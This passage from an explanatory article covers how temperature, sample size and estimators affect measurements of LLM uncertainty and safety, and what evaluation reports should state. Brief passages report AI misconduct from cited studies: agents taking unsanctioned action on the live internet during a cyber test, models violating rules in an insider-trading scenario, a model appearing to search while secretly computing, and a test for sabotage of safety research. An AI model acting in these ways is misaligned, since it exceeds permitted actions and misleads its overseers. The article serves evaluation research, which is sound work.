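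The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, which became less accurate and less well calibrated. Its accuracy fell from about 83% in the main experiment (averaged over the questions) to 77% at T = 1. The other reasoning model, s1.1-32B, stayed at 83% to 84%, so the decline may have more to do with DeepSeek-R1-70B than with reasoning in general. At T = 1, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest AUROC of the ten models (0.90) but also the largest calibration error, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

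The design of the test probably explains some of the stability. Each question had four options, and the researchers grouped answers by the option chosen, so there were no rare meanings to miss and few chances for clustering errors. They also shuffled the options before each answer. A model that favours the first option would therefore vary its answers at any temperature, which makes temperature matter less. The result is reassuring for multiple-choice tests, but it's weak evidence about a clinic that asks for free-text advice. Testoni and Calixto describe the comparison as exploratory and call for testing a wider range of temperatures.

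### Refusals that change from one sample to the next

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. In the October 2026 revision, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model.

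For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed, a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable, and recommends at least three responses per request when pooling temperatures, and more for important decisions.

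The broad conclusion is sound, but the percentages depend on the study's design. The share of requests with more than one label, which Larsen calls the flip rate, can only rise as a study collects more responses. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, five responses will include a different label 23% of the time, 20 responses 64% of the time, and 100 responses 99% of the time. The flip rate of 18% to 28% therefore describes 20 responses spread over four temperatures, rather than a fixed property of the models.

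Larsen also reports a stability index, which is the share of responses with the most common label. This is the agreement rate from earlier sections applied to refusals, so it too is biased upwards in small samples. A model will tend to look more stable when measured with five responses than with 20.

The 92.5% figure has the same bias because it is the average stability index. The chance that a response picked at random from the 20 matches their majority label is that label's share of the 20. Agreement reaches 100% at N = 20 only because that compares the sample with itself. A fairer test would compare a few responses with the majority label of a separate, larger set.

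Some of the variation in labels came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At T = 0, between 5% and 12% of requests still received more than one label, partly because of the rounding and batching effects described earlier. But Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text all five times for 154 requests, and the judge still labelled nine of them inconsistently. The judge therefore caused at least nine of this model's 81 flips at T = 0. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it alone could account for about 50 of the 81. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only one of the 643 requests with identical responses, so the size of this problem varies by model.

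The choice of judge also affected the average. Llama 3.1 70B classified 5.6% of the 35,005 responses from Llama and Qwen 2.5 as fully compliant, while Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 8.3% of the same responses that way. Drawing more samples would not remove this difference.

Many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Much of the instability was in requests for copyrighted text, where the right response is less clear than for requests about, for example, self-harm.

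Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical systems because labels were most stable at T = 0. But full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1. Larsen suggests that responses at this temperature may have been too incoherent to help with the request, which would make the low rate less reassuring. A stable model isn't necessarily safe, since one that always complied would have a perfect stability index. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models and refused least often, while Qwen 3 8B refused most often and tied for least stable. The study supports using a low temperature for consistency, but not to reduce harmful responses.

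### Three kinds of safety figure

Sample size affects three kinds of figure in Larsen's results differently: an average rate, a score for each prompt, and the chance that something happens at least once. Suppose a model responds harmfully to a certain prompt 1% of the time.

| Answers | Average measured rate | Standard error of the rate | Average entropy estimate (nats) | Chance of at least one harmful response |
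|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.9 points | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.1 points | 0.032 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 point | 0.050 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.3 points | 0.055 | Over 99.9% |

The average rate is unbiased at every sample size, and more answers make it more precise. The entropy estimate is too low with few answers and rises towards the true value of 0.056 as more are sampled. The chance of at least one harmful response is $1-(1-p)^N$, where p is the chance that a single response is harmful and N is the number of answers, so it can't be interpreted without knowing N.

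In Larsen's data, full compliance made up well below 10% of responses overall, but 13% of model-request pairs produced it at least once in 20 responses. A company that wants to know how many harmful responses to expect needs the average rate, while someone worried about a user repeating one request needs the "at least once" rate for a realistic number of attempts.

A precise average can still be wrong if the test conditions differ from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release by removing the last response from real ChatGPT conversations and having the model write a replacement. One of the behaviours was using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was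 35.2.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, so more samples would not have closed this gap. They suspect that the main cause was a different sampling pipeline, which they have since changed. Their predictions were usually much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

### Measuring moral judgements by sampling

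Researchers also use repeated sampling to study models' values, often with few answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested several models in an insider-trading scenario and counted how often they broke the rules. One model's violation rate varied by up to 48 percentage points across temperatures, compared with 3 to 10 points across six runs of 300 trials each at a fixed temperature.

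Chance alone would produce roughly this smaller amount of variation, which the paper treats as a noise floor that a lower temperature doesn't remove. The highest and lowest of six such runs will differ by about 7 points on average if the true violation rate is 50%, and by about 4 points if it is 10%. This noise depends on the violation rate and the number of trials, so there is no reason to expect a lower temperature to remove it unless it also moves the rate towards 0% or 100%. The 48-point difference is far too large for chance to explain.

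Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never broke the rules at any temperature setting, so the conclusion that they rarely do so seems robust. However, even zero violations in 300 trials would be compatible with a true violation rate of 1%. The setting may also have had no effect on GPT-5, since OpenAI generally fixes that model's temperature.

Entropy is more sensitive to the number of answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) computed the entropy of four models' choices in moral scenarios from six answers per scenario, and found all four generally consistent. But a model that makes the opposite choice 10% of the time would give six identical answers in 53% of scenarios, and its average entropy estimate would be 0.23 nats instead of the true 0.33. Six answers are enough to identify a model whose choices vary often, but not to distinguish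 one that always makes the same choice from one that makes the opposite choice 10% of the time.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared models by normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 and 0.157 for DeepSeek. Small-sample bias is lower for a limited set of verdicts than for free text, so the gap between DeepSeek and the other two is fairly credible. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude is so small that changing the temperature or sample size could plausibly reverse it.

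The same study found that scenarios with more varied verdicts were more likely to get a different verdict after small changes to the text. The correlation was 0.49 for DeepSeek but only 0.23 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's correlation may be lower because nearly all its scenarios score zero for verdict variation, which leaves little to correlate. A larger sample or a higher temperature might reveal a stronger relationship, so the lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4.1's uncertainty is less informative.

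Comparisons between companies' models are harder because researchers can't always use the same temperature. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) drew three answers per scenario, using T = 0 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models and the provider's default for Anthropic and OpenAI models. For any model and mode, the three answers gave different verdicts on at most 7 of 100 scenarios. The paper sensibly uses the three answers only as a check on noise, since differences in consistency between models would partly reflect their different temperatures.

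Lowering the temperature makes almost any model's moral judgments look more consistent. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found consistent moral preferences in 25 of 30 measurements at T = 0.5, and might have found fewer at T = 1. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), the robustness score measures how little a model's moral ratings vary, so it rises without limit as temperature approaches zero. The ranking of five OpenAI models stayed the same at all temperatures tested, so it is much more trustworthy than the scores.

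The ranking of models on a safety measure can change with temperature (T). *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) scores models on how their moral judgements compare with people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of ten individual models at T = 0, but at T = 1 five of the others scored higher.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 responses on average. A test that samples ten answers to each of 200 prompts collects 2,000 responses and has an 82% chance of missing the behaviour. After release, a million similar requests would produce about 100 cases. If the test finds none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.15%, or 1,500 cases per million.

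This calculation assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. If the behaviour instead occurs in 10% of responses to one prompt in 1,000, the average is still one in 10,000, but a set of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, sampling more responses per prompt would not reveal the behaviour. With a budget of 2,000 responses, sampling one response to each of 2,000 prompts gives an 18% chance of finding it, while sampling ten responses to each of 200 prompts gives 12%. Repeated sampling is better for measuring the risk of a known prompt than for finding risky prompts.

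Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much repeated sampling can change a safety result. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful response, first with a single greedy answer and then with 10,000 answers at T = 1.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
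|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The columns differ in both temperature and number of answers, so the increase is not due to repetition alone. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of answers. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers.

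Which of two models looks safer can change with the number of answers sampled if one has a few risky prompts and the other has many prompts with a tiny risk. Suppose Model P responds harmfully 5% of the time to a tenth of prompts, Model Q does so 0.05% of the time to half of them, and neither responds harmfully to the rest. With ten answers per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one harmful response is 4% for P and 0.25% for Q. With 10,000 answers per prompt, it is 10% for P and nearly 50% for Q. P is more dangerous for people who ask once, because its average rate of harmful responses is 20 times as high. Q is more dangerous only if someone asks the same thing more than about 450 times.

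Judge errors matter more as N grows. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 10,000 answers each. The same judge would raise the average rate of harmful responses by only 0.01 percentage points. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. Their 74% and 64% are hard to interpret without a very precise estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate, although the much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were not that common for every model.

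Some researchers forecast rare behaviours instead of waiting to observe them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour. They then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. If p is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

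$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a and b to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%, the formula predicts that one in 10,000 will exceed 4.6% and one in 100,000 will exceed 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to help decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not to compare two similar models. The forecast rests on only ten prompts and assumes that real users will send the same kinds of prompt as the test. In most experiments, the researchers also used the probability of a particular phrase or keyword instead of sampling repeatedly, which would have taken far more computation.

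Larger tests help, but they can still miss rare behaviours. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count before comparing rates, so zero cases in 100,000 responses becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000. This avoids treating an unobserved behaviour as impossible, but the half case is a convention and not evidence about the true rate.

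Several papers try to estimate such small probabilities more efficiently. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that sample a rare behaviour more often than the model would normally produce it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events, and presents this as a complement to forecasts of when failures will appear at scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies extreme resource use in 12 models and finds that its estimates vary substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. A small probability estimated from one set of prompts may therefore not apply to another.

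The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed cases. If a model had completed 300 relevant tasks without sabotage, the 95% upper bound on its sabotage rate would be about 1%. However, two Claude models often refused to engage, and a model has no opportunity for sabotage in a task it refuses. If a model had refused half of the 300 tasks, the upper bound would rise to about 2%.

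By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's account of a cybersecurity test in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts. If each case came from a separate attempt, the rate was about 16%, and even with only ten attempts there would have been an 82% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

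## What should a study report?

Readers can't interpret a mean entropy of 0.93 nats without knowing the temperature, the truncation setting and the number of answers sampled. Published results for language models often omit such settings.

### How often results come with their settings

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 benchmark results from papers, leaderboards and testing software and converted them to a common format. On average across 31 reporting formats, temperature was reported 23% of the time. Each format has equal weight, so one with a handful of results counts as much as one with thousands. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes this as model providers disclosing temperature "less than 25% of the time", but the paper averaged over reporting formats, not providers.

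Counting individual results gives a worse picture. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of them and the output length limit from 95.6%. The data come largely from the Every Eval Ever collection, so this second count is not independent confirmation. The gap between 23% and 6% suggests that the formats with the most results record temperature least often.

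For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

A setting left blank in the database may still have been disclosed. Whoever copied a score from a leaderboard may have missed a temperature given in an appendix. These are also ordinary benchmark results, and research on uncertainty scores tends to report settings more fully. The studies compared in the first section all state their temperature and number of answers.

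When studies omit their settings, disagreements between their results are hard to explain. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 52% of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold the researchers had set. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling variation, but few papers report enough information for readers to tell. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

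### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. It released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In early December, NIST's news list for the responsible centre still showed no final version.

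The most specific advice on decoding settings comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, tells evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, and to report reasoning effort and the provider that served the model. It also warns that outputs vary even at T = 0. Canada's industry department, ISED, gives less specific guidance. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for the model version, the temperature and the prompts, but does not mention truncation or the number of answers per prompt.

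The network also recommends running each test item several times and recording the number of runs. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft treats the choice of that number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 leading models, running each task five times, and argue that a system that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than an equally accurate one that fails different tasks from run to run.

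They are right that runs need to be repeated, but five are too few to establish consistency on a single task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would get the same outcome in all five runs 59% of the time.

The statistical uncertainty these documents discuss is mostly uncertainty about a model's average score. ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A companion NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), also separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which is always less certain because the questions themselves are a sample.

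Their statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Their performance on a given question was more consistent in the task about tables of data than in the one about logical fallacies, but it varied more between questions.

Of the measures in this guidance, inconsistency on the same question is the closest to a per-prompt uncertainty score, but it measures variation in correctness rather than in the answers themselves. Suppose A is the right answer in the running example, so the model is right 60% of the time. Its right-or-wrong score varies just as much if the other 40% is a single wrong answer as if it is split among four, but the entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.15 in the second.

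None of these bodies gives rules for reporting semantic entropy or similar scores. The Princeton researchers point out that the NIST draft omits confidence, but they propose asking the system how confident it is and comparing its answer with the outcome. Some of the general advice also applies here. The network asks evaluators to check automated judges against human judgements, and a model that clusters answers by meaning is such a judge.

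### A minimum report

A study of sampling-based uncertainty therefore needs its own list of what to report. The table gives an example for an invented study of 2,000 prompts, whose results can be calculated exactly. Half the prompts are like the running example, and the model's greedy answer to them is wrong. On the other half, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.1, and its greedy answer is right.

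| Item | Example entry | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Mean entropy over meanings at T = 1 without truncation, in nats | Bias is defined only relative to a stated target |
| Sampled answers | 10 per prompt, T = 1, top-p and top-k off, separate requests | The settings define the distribution, and N determines the size of the bias |
| Graded answer | One greedy answer per prompt | Other settings change which answers count as wrong |
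| Estimator | Plug-in from cluster counts, no correction | The same ten answers can give 1.09 nats or, with Chao–Shen, 1.42 |
| Clustering | Two-way entailment, with the model named. No errors in 150 matching and 150 non-matching pairs checked by hand | False splits raise the entropy and false merges lower it |
| Single-cluster rate | 18% | These prompts all tie at zero, so the score cannot rank them |
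| Model and provider | Exact weights, software version, dates, and any defaults left in place | One model name can cover several configurations |
| How settings were chosen | T = 1 to describe the model itself, N = 10 for cost, both fixed before the run | Settings tuned on the test prompts make results look too good |
| Raw data | Cluster sizes for every prompt, and the answers | Others can recompute the scores |

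The study's main results would be a mean entropy of 0.60 nats and an AUROC of 0.97. If the software applies both temperature and truncation, the entry for the sampled answers should also state which it applies first.

The clustering check needs both kinds of pair because a single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on one kind. If a study finds no errors in 150 pairs of one kind, the 95% upper bound on that error rate is 2%, by the same calculation as for unanimous answers. The pairs should come from the study's own prompts, since a clustering model that handles place names well may do badly on paragraphs of medical advice.

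A study should justify each setting by its effect on the quantity being measured. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) used T = 1 for every model, partly because earlier research had found that temperature has no significant effect on problem-solving performance. That reason is sensible for a study of accuracy but would be a poor one for a study of uncertainty, because the spread of answers can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same. In the running example, A is the most likely answer at every temperature, but the entropy more than doubles between T = 0.5 and T = 1.

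Researchers who tune a setting should do so on test items excluded from the final results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of testing. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point, but says the absolute number matters more than the percentage. Choosing among three temperatures should take far fewer items than rewriting a prompt many times.

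Studies should also check their grading. The Princeton researchers found that mistakes in one benchmark's answer key made systems look overconfident, because the key marked some confident, correct answers wrong. When they kept only tasks with verified answers, the measured ability to predict failure improved for almost every system.

Raw cluster sizes are the easiest item on the list to report and perhaps the most useful. Very different splits of the samples into clusters can give the same entropy estimate. A reader can use the sizes to apply a different estimator, calculate the agreement rate, test another threshold or subsample to a smaller N. For 2,000 prompts, the file would contain a few thousand small numbers.

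Repeating the clustering requires the text of the answers, not just the cluster sizes. Studies may be unable to publish that text if the prompts are harmful. ISED advises evaluators to withhold material that could help attackers and share metadata instead, and cluster sizes contain no information about how to carry out an attack. Studies that can publish everything can use the Every Eval Ever format, which already has fields for temperature and number of samples, and an optional companion file for individual outputs.

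### A sensitivity check

Reporting the settings tells readers what the researchers did, but not how much the choice mattered. A small extra experiment can show that:

1. Pick about 100 prompts at random from the test set.
2. Draw 50 answers to each at the main settings, including the ten already drawn.
3. Recompute every result with subsamples of five, ten and 25 answers.
4. Repeat the process at one or two other temperatures.

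Some papers already do parts of this. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each item at least 30 times at T = 0 on 20 models, then repeated the test on 11 of them at the temperature their developers recommend. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compares estimates from small budgets with a reference of 80 trials, and acknowledges that the reference is also a finite sample.

For the plug-in estimator, step 3 needs no random draws. If $n_k$ of the N answers belong to cluster k, the average estimate over all possible subsamples of m answers is

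$$\bar H_m = \sum_k \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(-\frac{j}{m}\ln\frac{j}{m}\right)\frac{\binom{n_k}{j}\binom{N-n_k}{m-j}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The fraction on the right is the chance that a subsample contains exactly j answers from cluster k. A random subsample of independent answers is also independent, so $\bar H_m$ equals on average the expected estimate from m fresh answers. If 100 answers to the running example split 60, 20, 11, 5 and 4, the formula gives 0.77 nats for five answers and 0.95 for ten, close to the true averages of 0.76 and 0.93. The subsamples must be drawn without replacement, because picking the same answer twice would count it as two answers that agree.

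An AUROC computed from $\bar H_5$ would be too high, because averaging over all subsamples removes the noise that a real five-answer score would have. The researchers should instead draw one five-answer subsample for each prompt, compute the AUROC, repeat this perhaps 100 times, and average the results.

The next table gives the expected results for the invented study.

| Temperature | Answers per prompt | Mean entropy estimate (nats) | Single-cluster rate | AUROC |
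|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.49 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 18% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.3% | Over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.17 | 71% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.21 | 56% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.26 | 27% | Over 0.99 |

The mean entropy depends far more on temperature than on sample size. Fifty answers at T = 0.5 give less than half the mean entropy that ten answers give at T = 1. The lower temperature affects AUROC at five or ten answers but hardly at all at 50. Given enough answers, the score would still rank these prompts well if the temperature or sample size changed, but the mean entropy of 0.60 nats holds only for the stated settings. These patterns would be less clear in real data.

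The subsamples also give a rough estimate of how much entropy is still missing. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, doubling the sample halves it, so the rise from N/2 to N equals the bias that remains. In the invented study, the estimate at T = 1 rises by 0.11 nats between five and ten answers, and at ten answers it is still 0.14 nats below the true mean of 0.74.

The rule fails when there are many rare meanings. If a prompt has one meaning with probability 0.80 and twenty with probability 0.01 each, the estimate rises by 0.14 nats but is still 0.48 nats too low. A curve that is still rising at 50 answers therefore shows that the estimate is too low, but a nearly flat curve is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

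### Variation between prompts and between answers

Error bars on a mean score depend on what the researchers want to generalise to. With ten answers per prompt at T = 1, the scores in the invented study have a variance of 0.173. Differences between the two kinds of prompt account for 0.111 of this, and random variation in the model's answers accounts for the other 0.062.

For a claim about these 2,000 prompts alone, the standard error includes only the second source and is √(0.062/2000), or 0.006 nats. For a claim about all prompts of the same kind, it includes both sources and rises to 0.009 nats. Keller and colleagues draw this distinction for accuracy.

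A researcher needs more than one score per prompt to separate the two sources of variation in real data. The researcher can divide each prompt's 50 answers from the sensitivity check into five groups of ten and compute a score from each group. The spread among a prompt's five scores measures the variation between answers, and the rest of the spread across all the scores comes from differences between prompts.

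Resampling whole prompts, each with all its answers, avoids the mistake of treating all 20,000 answers as independent observations. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that counting repeated runs of the same question as separate data makes significance tests unreliable. At T = 0, for example, rerunning a benchmark ten times would mostly reproduce the same outputs, and the error bars would shrink even though the researchers had learned almost nothing.

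Drawing more answers per prompt would not make the standard error for new prompts much smaller. With 100 answers instead of ten, it would still be about 0.009, because each score would be less noisy but the scores for the two kinds of prompt would be further apart. The reason to draw more answers is to reduce the bias, which neither error bar includes.

### Is this too expensive?

Most of the minimum report takes almost no extra work, since the researchers already know their settings and have the cluster sizes on disk. A person has to check the clustering, but at 20 seconds a pair, 300 pairs take less than two hours.

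The sensitivity check requires extra computation. The hypothetical study generates 22,000 answers, including the graded ones. Sampling 50 answers to each of 100 prompts at two temperatures adds 9,000 more, or about 40%. This percentage would be smaller in a larger study because 100 prompts would still be enough.

A team that lacks the resources for this can still subsample its ten answers to five, which requires no new answers. In the invented study, that alone would show that both the mean entropy and the AUROC depend on the number of answers. It wouldn't show the effect of temperature, but running even 30 prompts at a second temperature would be better than running none.

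When a study doesn't publish its answers and cluster sizes, other teams that need them have to pay to generate them again. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever collection would cost up to $370,000, even without agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

### What if the settings are hidden?

Some providers fix the temperature or ignore the value a user requests, and few describe everything that happens between the model and the reply. Researchers can still report the settings they requested, what the provider documented at the time, and which settings remain unknown. Batzner and colleagues record a missing setting as missing instead of filling in a default, so that nobody mistakes an assumption for a fact.

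If the provider of a closed service may be truncating, a study of that service can't claim to estimate the model's untruncated entropy at T = 1. It can instead estimate how much the service's answers varied under its default settings between two dates, which is often what a customer wants to know.

Researchers can also still do half of the sensitivity check, because they control the number of answers. If the service offers several levels of reasoning effort, they can vary that instead of the temperature. Repeating the same 100 prompts a few weeks later would help show whether the provider had changed something. If the service accepts a temperature but may be ignoring it, researchers can send the same prompts at two very different values. Similar spreads at both would be a reason to suspect that the setting has no effect, and to report the result as one temperature instead of two.
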